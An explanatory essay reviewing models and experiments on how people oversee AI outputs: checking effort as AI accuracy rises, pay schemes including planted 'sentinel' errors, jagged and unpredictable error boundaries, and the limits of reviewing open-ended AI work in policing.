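Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter deciding whether to accept an AI's judgement of a job candidate. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision, a, determines how well the scores separate strong candidates from weak ones. A strong candidate scores below any value x with probability x^a, and the scores of weak candidates are the mirror image. The recruiter sees the score and either accepts the AI's judgement or spends effort C to find out the truth for certain. Checking is worthwhile only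 if the chance of being wrong without it is greater than C.

Suppose half the candidates are strong and C is 0.1, meaning that a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The recruiter then checks only candidates who have between a 10% and a 90% chance of being strong. The lower cut-off score, s, satisfies s/(1 − s) = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a − 1)). The team makes a mistake when a strong candidate scores below s or a weak candidate scores above 1 − s, so its error rate is s^a. The AI alone, accepting everyone who scores above 0.5, has an error rate of 0.5^a.

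| AI precision (a) | Error rate, AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Catch rate | Error rate, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 5% | 77% | 0.4% |

Replacing the first AI with the second halves the AI's errors but raises the team's errors by more than half, because the recruiter checks about half as many candidates. With the third AI, the recruiter checks hardly anyone, but the AI is accurate enough that the team does better than with either of the others. With these numbers, a firm whose AI errs 25% of the time would have to replace it with one that errs less than about 5% of the time for the team to do better.

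The recruiter benefits from each of these improvements. Counting both errors and checking effort, the recruiter's average loss per candidate falls from 0.09 to 0.056 to 0.008. With the second AI, the effort saved outweighs the loss from mistakes. This benefits someone who bears both, but not an employer who bears only the mistakes or a patient whose scan nobody checked.

Dell'Acqua also shows that underestimating the AI makes the team more accurate in this model. If the AI's precision is 3 but the recruiter believes it is 2, they check 73% of candidates instead of 41%, and the team's error rate falls from 1.6% to 0.1%. Distrust does no harm here because checking always reveals the truth, but it can do a lot of harm when people's own judgement is worse than the system's, as the disuse of alarms shows.

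The assumption of perfect checking also has the odd consequence that a team with a completely useless AI never makes a mistake, because the recruiter checks everyone. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that if checking were imperfect, a better AI could still lower the team's accuracy, although a perfect AI would beat the human working alone.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. Checking is imperfect, and more effort finds more errors but with diminishing returns. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, but the effort it takes is not.

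Suppose a worker can spot errors fairly well, and redoing the task lowers their payoff by 2.5 units. Under the paper's default payoffs, this worker checks carefully enough to catch 58% of the AI's errors when it is wrong 35% of the time, but only 21% when it is wrong 10% of the time. They stop checking when the error rate is below 6.25%.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
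| 35% | 58% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 21% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.0% |

The catch rate falls much faster than in the recruiter model, yet fewer errors get through at each step. In both models, a rational overseer catches a smaller share of errors when the system is more accurate. The models differ on whether the total number of errors that get through rises, which depends on how checking works. The total is more likely to rise if a check is all-or-nothing and nearly always succeeds, because an overseer who skips such a check misses errors it would almost certainly have caught.

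Huang and colleagues also found that behaviour can change suddenly when a worker is bad at spotting the AI's errors. Suppose a worker gets a task right 75% of the time by hand, using 1.25 units of effort, and can't spot AI errors at all. If the AI is right 65% of the time, they do the task themselves. If it improves to 67%, the effort saved outweighs the worker's expected loss from extra mistakes, and they hand the whole task to the AI. The slight improvement in the AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 67%. The employer can't lose out this way if the worker values success, failure and effort exactly as the employer does.

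One clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases illustrate how real data could fit the model. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone got 14 right. These results are consistent with trading accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases is far too small to establish that the clinician did so.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

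Dell'Acqua tested his theory by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to decide whether each person's mathematics was good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he had built the résumés from an international survey that measured adults' mathematical skills. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

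He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four résumés without AI and then eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 résumés, on which they received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

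The figures below add each group's estimated difference to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

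This experiment's main result is weak, although people often cite it as proof that better AI makes people decide worse. Recruiters with the 75% AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the scale that also counts confidence, the gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Recruiters with the better AI also scored slightly higher than those with no AI, though not significantly so, whereas Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that they did worse.

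The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. The number of clicks, a measure of how much of a résumé they opened, didn't differ significantly.

But the timings only partly fit the theory. In the model, any AI reduces people's effort. In the experiment, recruiters spent about as long on each résumé with the 85% AI as with no AI, and 50% longer with the 75% AI. Perhaps a recruiter who disagreed with the weaker AI took time to work out which of them was right. If so, the experiment is clearer evidence that an unreliable assistant creates work than that a good one reduces people's effort.

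In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) objected that the best policy would have been to remove the recruiters. The 85% AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points. It would also have beaten the recruiters with the 75% AI and those with none, and roughly tied with those who had a perfect AI. The recruiters with the perfect AI scored only 84.8% because they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Collins's accuracy figures for the groups match Dell'Acqua's results, although at one point he gives the weaker AI's accuracy as 85% instead of 75%.

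Dell'Acqua's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of the AI's errors that recruiters caught, which he did not report. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected its advice on about 26 résumés in 100 and ended up 10.6 points less accurate than the AI. They must therefore have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected its advice on about 47 résumés in 100 and ended up about as accurate as the AI, so they must have corrected nearly 24 of its 25 errors and overturned about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations.

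On this estimate, the catch rate was about 52% with the better AI and 95% with the worse one, which supports Dell'Acqua's account of attention better than his own accuracy results do. The 95% figure is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. The estimate also assumes that the AIs were exactly 85% and 75% accurate on the final 32 résumés. Still, it supports Collins on the practical question, because most of the harm came from recruiters overruling correct advice. The economic models leave this harm out. Dell'Acqua's, for example, assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong.

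Collins also pointed out that the groups received different descriptions of their AI. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the accuracy figures. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but was more confident that the difference in time would. If the wording mattered, an employer could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly instead of using a worse one.

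*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases had almost no benefit.

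That arrangement only works if the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right. It would suit a narrow classifier with well-tested probabilities better than the general agents in the Princeton study, whose stated confidence was often little help in telling their successes from their failures.

### What it costs to pay for vigilance

If people check less because checking isn't worth the effort, an employer could try paying them more for correct results. Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that this becomes very expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, a rational manager may decide against combining a person and an AI even if the two together would produce the best results. The manager may instead delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose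 a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know when to check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e). The employer sees only whether the final output is right. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and can never be negative, and the worker cares only about average pay, then the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as p falls.

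A worker's checking effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. Suppose effort e catches an error with probability q(e) = e and costs the worker e²/2. If the worker earns a bonus R for each correct output, a little more effort raises their expected pay by R × p per unit of effort and their cost by e per unit, so they choose e = R × p. Getting them to catch half the errors (e = 0.5) therefore takes a bonus of 0.5/p.

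| AI error rate | Bonus per correct output | Expected pay per output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

In every row, the effort of checking costs the worker only 0.125 per output. Almost all the rest of the pay rewards the worker for outputs the AI got right without help. Each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the employer pays about ten times as much per output to catch a tenth as many errors, or about a hundred times as much per caught error.

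The condition that pay can't be negative matters a lot. With an error rate of 1%, an employer could instead pay a flat 0.375 per output and fine the worker 50 for each uncaught error. The worker would make the same effort, and the wage would cover both the effort and the average fine. Professional liability works somewhat like this, since a doctor or lawyer who signs off on a serious mistake can lose far more than the fee. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500, more than a thousand times the pay for an output, and few people would accept a job with that risk.

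Yin and colleagues also show that under nonlinear pay rules, required pay still grows without limit as p falls, though their lower bound rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. But their proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can adjust the rule to it.

For instance, with an error rate of 1%, the employer could pay nothing for individual outputs and a bonus of about 82 for a batch of 100 with no mistakes. A worker making an effort of 0.5 would earn that bonus about 61% of the time and would have the same incentive as with a bonus of 50 per output. The expected cost would be about 50 for the whole batch instead of about 50 for each output. But this scheme requires the employer to find out whether all 100 outputs are right, and an employer who could do that easily would have little need for the worker.

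A related problem can arise even if the AI's error rate stays the same. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In the model, a careful worker always succeeds, while a careless one succeeds with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the employer must pay at least its extra cost divided by 1 − q, the chance that careless work fails.

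Suppose careful work costs the worker 4 and careless work costs 2, and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. To get careful work, the employer must pay 10 for success. If AI cuts the costs to 3.5 and 1, the gap widens from 2 to 2.5, and the employer must pay 12.5 even though both kinds of work have become easier. Fahn and colleagues show that some employers will then settle for low-paid, careless work, even where careful work would create more value in total.

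This matters for broad systems because a general assistant, reliable or not, can make passable work easy to produce in almost any task. In the other models, its high error rate should encourage checking, but the ease of handing in its first draft discourages it. Fahn and colleagues based their assumption on studies of AI in writing, customer support and similar work, and did not measure checking.

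### Planting errors to make checking pay

Yin and colleagues propose making the reward for checking independent of the AI's natural error rate. The employer secretly turns a small share of tasks into sentinel tasks, in which the AI's output contains a known error, and pays a bonus only when the worker corrects the error. Anthropic similarly planted commands in its trial of permission prompts, but it used them to measure attention and offered no reward.

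If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is b, the worker in the earlier example chooses an effort of ρ × b. When 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of 10 produces an effort of 0.5. This effort doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so the bonus stays at 10 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The expected bonus is 0.25 per task, compared with 499.75 under accuracy-based pay at a 0.1% error rate. Because workers can't tell which tasks are sentinels, they have to put the same effort into every task.

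Sentinel tasks solve the motivation problem, but searching for rare errors remains expensive. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 tasks would cost 250 in bonuses and catch about half a real error on average, so each error caught would cost more than 500. That is about 2,000 times cheaper than under accuracy-based pay, but the cost per error still rises tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. An employer may reasonably decide that the remaining errors are not worth finding unless each one could do great harm.

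The calculation also leaves out the work of making the sentinels. Somebody has to know the right answer to each one, and the AI has to produce a convincing wrong answer on demand. For employers who don't control the AI, Yin and colleagues suggest adding tasks that it is known to get wrong, but this changes the mix of work. In live work, someone must also correct any planted error the worker misses before it affects anything else. This is simple for a batch of data labels but difficult when an agent is changing files as it works.

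Workers must also be unable to recognise the sentinels. If planted errors look different from natural ones, people can learn to catch the planted ones and collect the bonus without finding any others. An employer can avoid this more easily with the head-scan tool than with a general assistant, for which it would have to imagine errors in contracts, code and medical advice.

A bonus for correcting planted errors could also encourage people to change outputs that were right. Workers in the model never do this, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently did it often. Similarly, searchers given bursts of frequent targets started to report more targets that weren't there. An employer could reduce the problem by including tasks with known correct outputs and penalising changes to them, but workers would then spend even more time on tests.

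In Yin and colleagues' tests on survey and protein data, their scheme cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80%. But the workers were simulated and responded to the bonus exactly as the formula assumes. The scheme also assumes that all workers are alike and that the employer knows how effort translates into corrected errors, neither of which is likely in an ordinary workplace.

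## Errors in places the overseer cannot predict

Sentinel tasks push workers to check everything equally carefully, but few overseers have time for that in ordinary work. They choose which outputs to check, so the share of errors they catch depends on how well they can guess where the errors are.

Suppose two systems are each 95% accurate, making 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. The overseer has time to check 100 outputs and recognises any error they look at. One system makes all its errors in a recognisable tenth of its tasks, such as contracts in a foreign language, so the overseer checks those 100 outputs and catches all 50 errors. The other system's errors are spread evenly across its tasks, so checking any 100 outputs catches about 5 errors and misses about 45, leaving a residual error rate of about 4.5%.

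A wrong idea of where the errors are is worse than no idea. If 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, all on tasks that look easy, an overseer who checks the 100 hardest-looking outputs will catch no errors, while checking 100 at random would catch about 5.

### What makes an error boundary learnable

The error boundary is the line an overseer can learn between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that two properties of the boundary and one of the task affected both how well people understood the AI's errors and the results they achieved with it. A boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong on blurred images". It is stochastic if the system gets some blurred images right and others wrong, so that even the best rule gives only the probability of an error. The task property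 is dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more possible rules for the overseer to consider.

An AI system is jagged when its ability is uneven across tasks that look equally hard to a person. An overseer of such a system cannot rely on the simplest rule for predicting errors, that the system fails when the task is hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. A model that is worse than people by the same margin at everything counts as smooth, because its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

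Breadth tends to make it harder to learn where a system fails. Head scans differ in a limited number of ways, but a request to a general assistant can be about anything. Users of a broad system also get less experience with each kind of task. If a system is wrong 10% of the time on some kind of task, a user needs 29 outputs of that kind to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. Someone who uses an assistant for 20 such kinds of task needs 29 outputs of each kind.

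| Error rate | Outputs needed for one kind of task | Outputs needed for 20 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that the user notices every error, which is doubtful when the output is open-ended and hard to judge. One error is also rarely enough to reveal a pattern, and the developer may update the model before the user has learned much about the old one. But the table also shows an advantage of unreliability, since frequent errors reveal the boundary sooner and make a broad system easier to map than an equally broad one that seldom errs.

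Breadth doesn't always lead to scattered errors. A general assistant might be reliable at everything except handwriting, and its users could learn that in an afternoon. Bastani and Cachon recommend this sort of predictable weakness. A narrow tool can also have scattered errors. The overseers of the head-scan tool know what its mistakes look like, but if its misses follow no visible pattern, they don't know which scans to recheck.

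### Gans's model of uneven knowledge

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats jaggedness as a problem of information. In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer follows Brownian motion, a random path that tends to wander further as the distance grows, so the AI's estimates are worst midway between two known points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is d(X − d)/X, which reaches a maximum of X/4 at the midpoint and averages X/6 over the gap.

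Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose known points are the pylons. Suppose its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span under their feet averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the value calculated from the average gap.

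An answer is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where error is the squared error and q is the largest squared error the user can tolerate. A user who can't see the gaps has to use the AI for everything or for nothing, and using it is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). If the user can see the gaps, they rely on the AI near the known points but not in the middle of long gaps.

Knowing where an AI's gaps are can be very valuable. An AI exactly at the threshold is worth nothing to a user who can't see its gaps. Gans's formulas imply that a user who can see them would rely on the AI for about 60% of tasks and get about a third of the value of an AI that never erred. The model is about whether to use an AI, not how to oversee one, but an overseer who could see the gaps would know which outputs to check.

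Doubling the density of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but people still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans concludes that larger models make fewer errors without becoming more even in relative terms.

That conclusion depends on the new points landing at random. Suppose the developer of the original bridge can add one pylon. A pylon in the middle of the long span cuts the average span under a person's feet from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of the short span cuts it only to 6.6. A test that counted every span equally would give the same score in both cases, since the simple average is 3.3 metres either way. A developer who looks for the long gaps can therefore make an AI more even, but needs tests that reveal them. Real benchmarks don't sample gaps equally, so the factor of two is an illustration, not an estimate of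 how much benchmarks make AI look better than it is.

Users have to learn by trial and error where an AI is unreliable. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. He also describes a trap in which people who have learned to avoid an AI for some kind of task get no evidence when it improves. By the same logic, overseers who have learned to trust an AI for some kind of task and stopped checking its work get no evidence if an update makes it worse.

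### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People who don't know an AI's weaknesses tend to assume that it struggles with the same things people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its results were uncorrelated with how hard people found the problems. They then paid 911 participants to predict its performance accurately. The participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. The slope of this relationship was −0.32, about half the −0.65 found when others predicted a person's performance, but the correct slope for ChatGPT was zero.

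In another of their experiments, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a person or to an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half the tasks had a blue label and half a green one. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both colours, while people succeeded 78% of the time on blue tasks and 23% on green ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green tasks. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, only 55% of participants settled on this policy, and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything.

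Some of these mistakes were probably bad luck. A participant who divided the 30 blue tasks equally between person and AI would see 15 results for each, too few to reveal a 12-point gap reliably. But luck can't easily explain why the human-like presentation made things worse. So many people also failed to find a boundary that the experimenters had marked with colours, which is discouraging because few users of a general assistant get such clear labels.

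Human judgments of difficulty are sometimes a better guide to where models will fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) tested several families of language models and found that questions people considered easy were usually easier for the models too. But it found no range of difficulty, however low, in which either the models made no errors or human supervisors could be relied on to spot them. Early models often avoided questions, while later ones were much more likely to give plausible wrong answers. Those models are now several generations old, but the result still shows that a rule can be right on average without identifying any outputs that are safe to leave unchecked.

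Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam and found that models generally did worse in the categories where people did better (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. An overseer who double-checked only the answers they would have found hard to work out could catch fewer errors here than one who picked answers at random. However, the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, so this pattern may be weaker in everyday use.

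Errors on easy tasks do not necessarily deter people from using an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

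The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants bid nearly the same after failures on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) as after failures on hard ones ($0.25). The difference could be chance (p = 0.16) and was smaller than Anthis and colleagues had expected. They suggest that how clearly users see the boundary between what an AI can and can't do matters, as well as whether that boundary matches their expectations. For example, people don't mind that a calculator can do arithmetic but can't write a letter. Both patterns of failure in the experiment were easy to notice, and the team proposes testing patterns that aren't.

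Participants also reacted weakly to the number of failures. At face value, an attempt is worth $0.45 at a 90% success rate and $0.25 at a 50% rate, but the bids differed by only $0.06 instead of $0.20. Participants had reasons not to take the rates at face value, since the new diagrams were different and they had to write the descriptions themselves. Still, if people adjust this little after seeing half of an AI's attempts fail, a few errors in daily use may hardly change how much they rely on it.

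### Consultants beyond the boundary

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on jaggedness, which tested what happens when skilled professionals use AI for a task it can't do. Of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part, some worked without AI, some with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

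About half of the consultants planned a new shoe product through 18 tasks that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant gave it only the instructions and files.

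| Brand recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, rated from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The prompt training did not protect the consultants and may have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is only borderline significant (p = 0.08). People can evidently know how to use a model without knowing where it fails. Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored incorrect recommendations about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence when they were written with AI than when they were written without it. A manager who judges a report by how well it is argued would be less likely to question the ones written with AI.

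The consultants would have done better without AI, but they did not accept its answer blindly. If GPT-4 gave all of them the wrong recommendation, 60% to 71% rejected it, a much higher catch rate than in the trial of permission prompts. The true rate was probably lower, because some consultants may have worked out the answer without asking the model.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people can't tell where the boundary is. It included only one task beyond the boundary, chosen so that the model would fail, and each consultant worked on only one of the two sets of tasks. Nobody had to predict which tasks GPT-4 would handle well. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case, so the experiment doesn't show where the boundary is today. It still shows how an unnoticed boundary can affect people's work.

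### One level of trust for the whole system

An overseer may monitor more and less reliable functions in the same way even when the functions are visibly separate. Foroughi and colleagues had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Eye-tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, and the share of failures they detected barely changed with reliability. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high. The researchers concluded that people default to system-wide trust, meaning they trust all of a system's functions equally even though the functions differ in reliability.

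Dividing attention equally is a poor use of an overseer's time when some displays are less reliable than others. Suppose three displays give 100 readings each, with 30, 15 and 5 errors, and the overseer can check only 100 of the 300 readings. Dividing the checks equally catches about 17 of the 50 errors, while checking only the least reliable display catches 30.

System-wide trust is a problem caused by breadth itself, since the overseer of a tool with only one function needs only one level of trust. A general assistant may encourage system-wide trust more than the displays did, because it writes a tax calculation and a birthday message in the same window and the same fluent style. No experiment covered here has tested this, and the participants in the display experiment had little time to discover the differences. A person who works with the same assistant for a year may learn to treat its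 functions differently.

Telling people where to look can help. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson told operators that an automated system's reliability depended on the context, and found that this helped them detect its failures. The remedy takes little effort because it changes neither the system nor the number of errors. But someone first has to discover the context in which the failures occur and describe it so that operators can recognise it while they work.

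### How uneven current models are

Some developers now measure where their systems fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents speed up its research and where their performance is still uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the agents succeed without human help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

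Unevenness of this kind makes oversight easier. With 100 tasks of each type, the agents would fail 21 monitoring tasks and 75 coding tasks. An overseer who checked only the code would review half the outputs and find 78% of the failures. Some of those failures would be obvious without a check, such as an agent that gives up, so the figures do not measure hidden errors. But they show that jaggedness is harmful mainly when nobody has identified which tasks the agents do well and which they do badly. If the overseer knew only the average success rate of 52% and could not tell the two types of task apart, they would have no reason to check one output over another.

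The errors in Humanity's First Exam are much harder to label. Most come from misreading pictures, but an overseer who checked every answer about a picture would be checking 58% of the answers to find about three-quarters of the errors, which is only a little better than choosing answers at random.

More specific rules don't work well either, because a model that fails one question usually succeeds on close variants of it. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one version, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Gemini 4 Carbon had an estimated 80.5% chance of answering every version in a family correctly on four tries each, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on different versions were unrelated. Seeing a model count the mugs in one picture correctly is therefore weak evidence that it will count them correctly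 in the next.

Asking a model the same question again can expose errors it makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions it got wrong on only some. Asking a different model is not a dependable check either, because models from different companies often failed the same version of a question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, and 78 of the 108 tries at it failed. The other three versions together had only 11 failures.

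The wrong answers give the overseer few clues that they are wrong. In about 32% to 40% of the failures, depending on which AI model classified them, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In only 13% to 19% of the failures did the model express doubt or offer an alternative answer. The researchers did not count how often models expressed doubt when they were right, so even these signs may not help the overseer tell errors from correct answers.

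### Whether jaggedness is temporary

Models are improving so fast that today's boundaries may not matter for long. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's estimate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. On the consistency measure in Humanity's First Exam, scores rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

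There is also some evidence that models' abilities are becoming more even across tasks. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, with each score measured in human standard deviations above or below the human average. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of a human expert group in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index was 0.91.

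Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers offer the calculation only as an illustration. Even a falling index would not necessarily help an overseer, because the formula caps each score, for instance at 3 standard deviations. A model that reached the cap on every task would have an index of zero and count as perfectly smooth, but its remaining errors could still be anywhere.

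*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that progress alone will make failures predictable. The paper measures software tasks by how long they take a person, and compares the length at which a model succeeds half the time with the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The 80% length stayed at about a fifth of the 50% length throughout, so Mythos would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about three hours and 50% of those that take 16.

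The boundary has moved to much longer tasks but is as blurred as before. If it were sharp, the two lengths would be nearly the same, and an overseer could check every task above a certain length. The equivalent ratio for people is even lower, at 0.04, so the blur is not peculiar to AI. Length is also only one feature of a task, and another feature might predict failure better.

Mineault and colleagues attribute jaggedness to gaps in the training data. Text and code record what people produced but seldom how they noticed and corrected their mistakes, so models are poorly trained in catching and fixing errors. If they are right, developers can fix jaggedness, but only by collecting the missing data and testing for the missing skills. This is consistent with Gans's model, in which a developer can make an AI's abilities more even by filling the longest gaps in its knowledge, but not by adding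 knowledge at random.

Even steady improvement makes it harder for overseers to learn where a model fails, because errors become rarer. When the error rate on some kind of task falls from 10% to 1%, a user needs about ten times as many outputs to be fairly sure of seeing an error, and a new model may replace the old one before then. Overseers may therefore know less about where the improved model fails than they knew about the less reliable one before it.

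The objection is still largely right about total harm. The overseer who checked 100 of the scattered system's 1,000 outputs missed 45 of its 50 errors. If the system improved until it made only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, an overseer who caught none of them would let through 5. Unpredictable errors keep the catch rate low, but they do the most damage when the system also makes errors often.

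## Checking open-ended work compared with checking a fixed output

Choosing the right outputs to check only helps if the overseer can recognise the errors in them. A radiologist who rechecks a head scan for a bleed only has to decide whether there is one. A detective who checks an AI's summary of a case file has to decide whether each statement is true, whether the emphasis is fair and whether anything important is missing. If checking takes as long as writing the summary would have, the AI has saved no time.

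### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, base a case against general-purpose AI in police work on this difficulty. Its supporters want police to use it for drafting reports, triaging demand and summarising intelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. A narrow tool gives a bounded output, such as a risk score or a face match, and its developers have measured how often it is wrong.
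2. The officer does not have to check the tool's workings. They add context that the tool lacks, allow for its known weaknesses and take responsibility for the decision.
3. A general system does the analyst's own work and returns a finished analysis. A reviewer can find an error in it only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out again.
4. The system therefore saves time only to the extent that people relax their oversight.

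Relins and Birks conclude that human review of such work is "incoherent" as a safeguard, because it is supposed to provide both the time saved by automation and the protection of human judgement.

They also argue that narrow tools are safer because they are hard to build. Developers need labelled examples to train one, so they must first decide what a correct answer is, and they can then count the tool's errors. With a general model, people can start a new use by writing a prompt, without defining success first. A police force also can't easily reserve careful checking for high-stakes uses, because a summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

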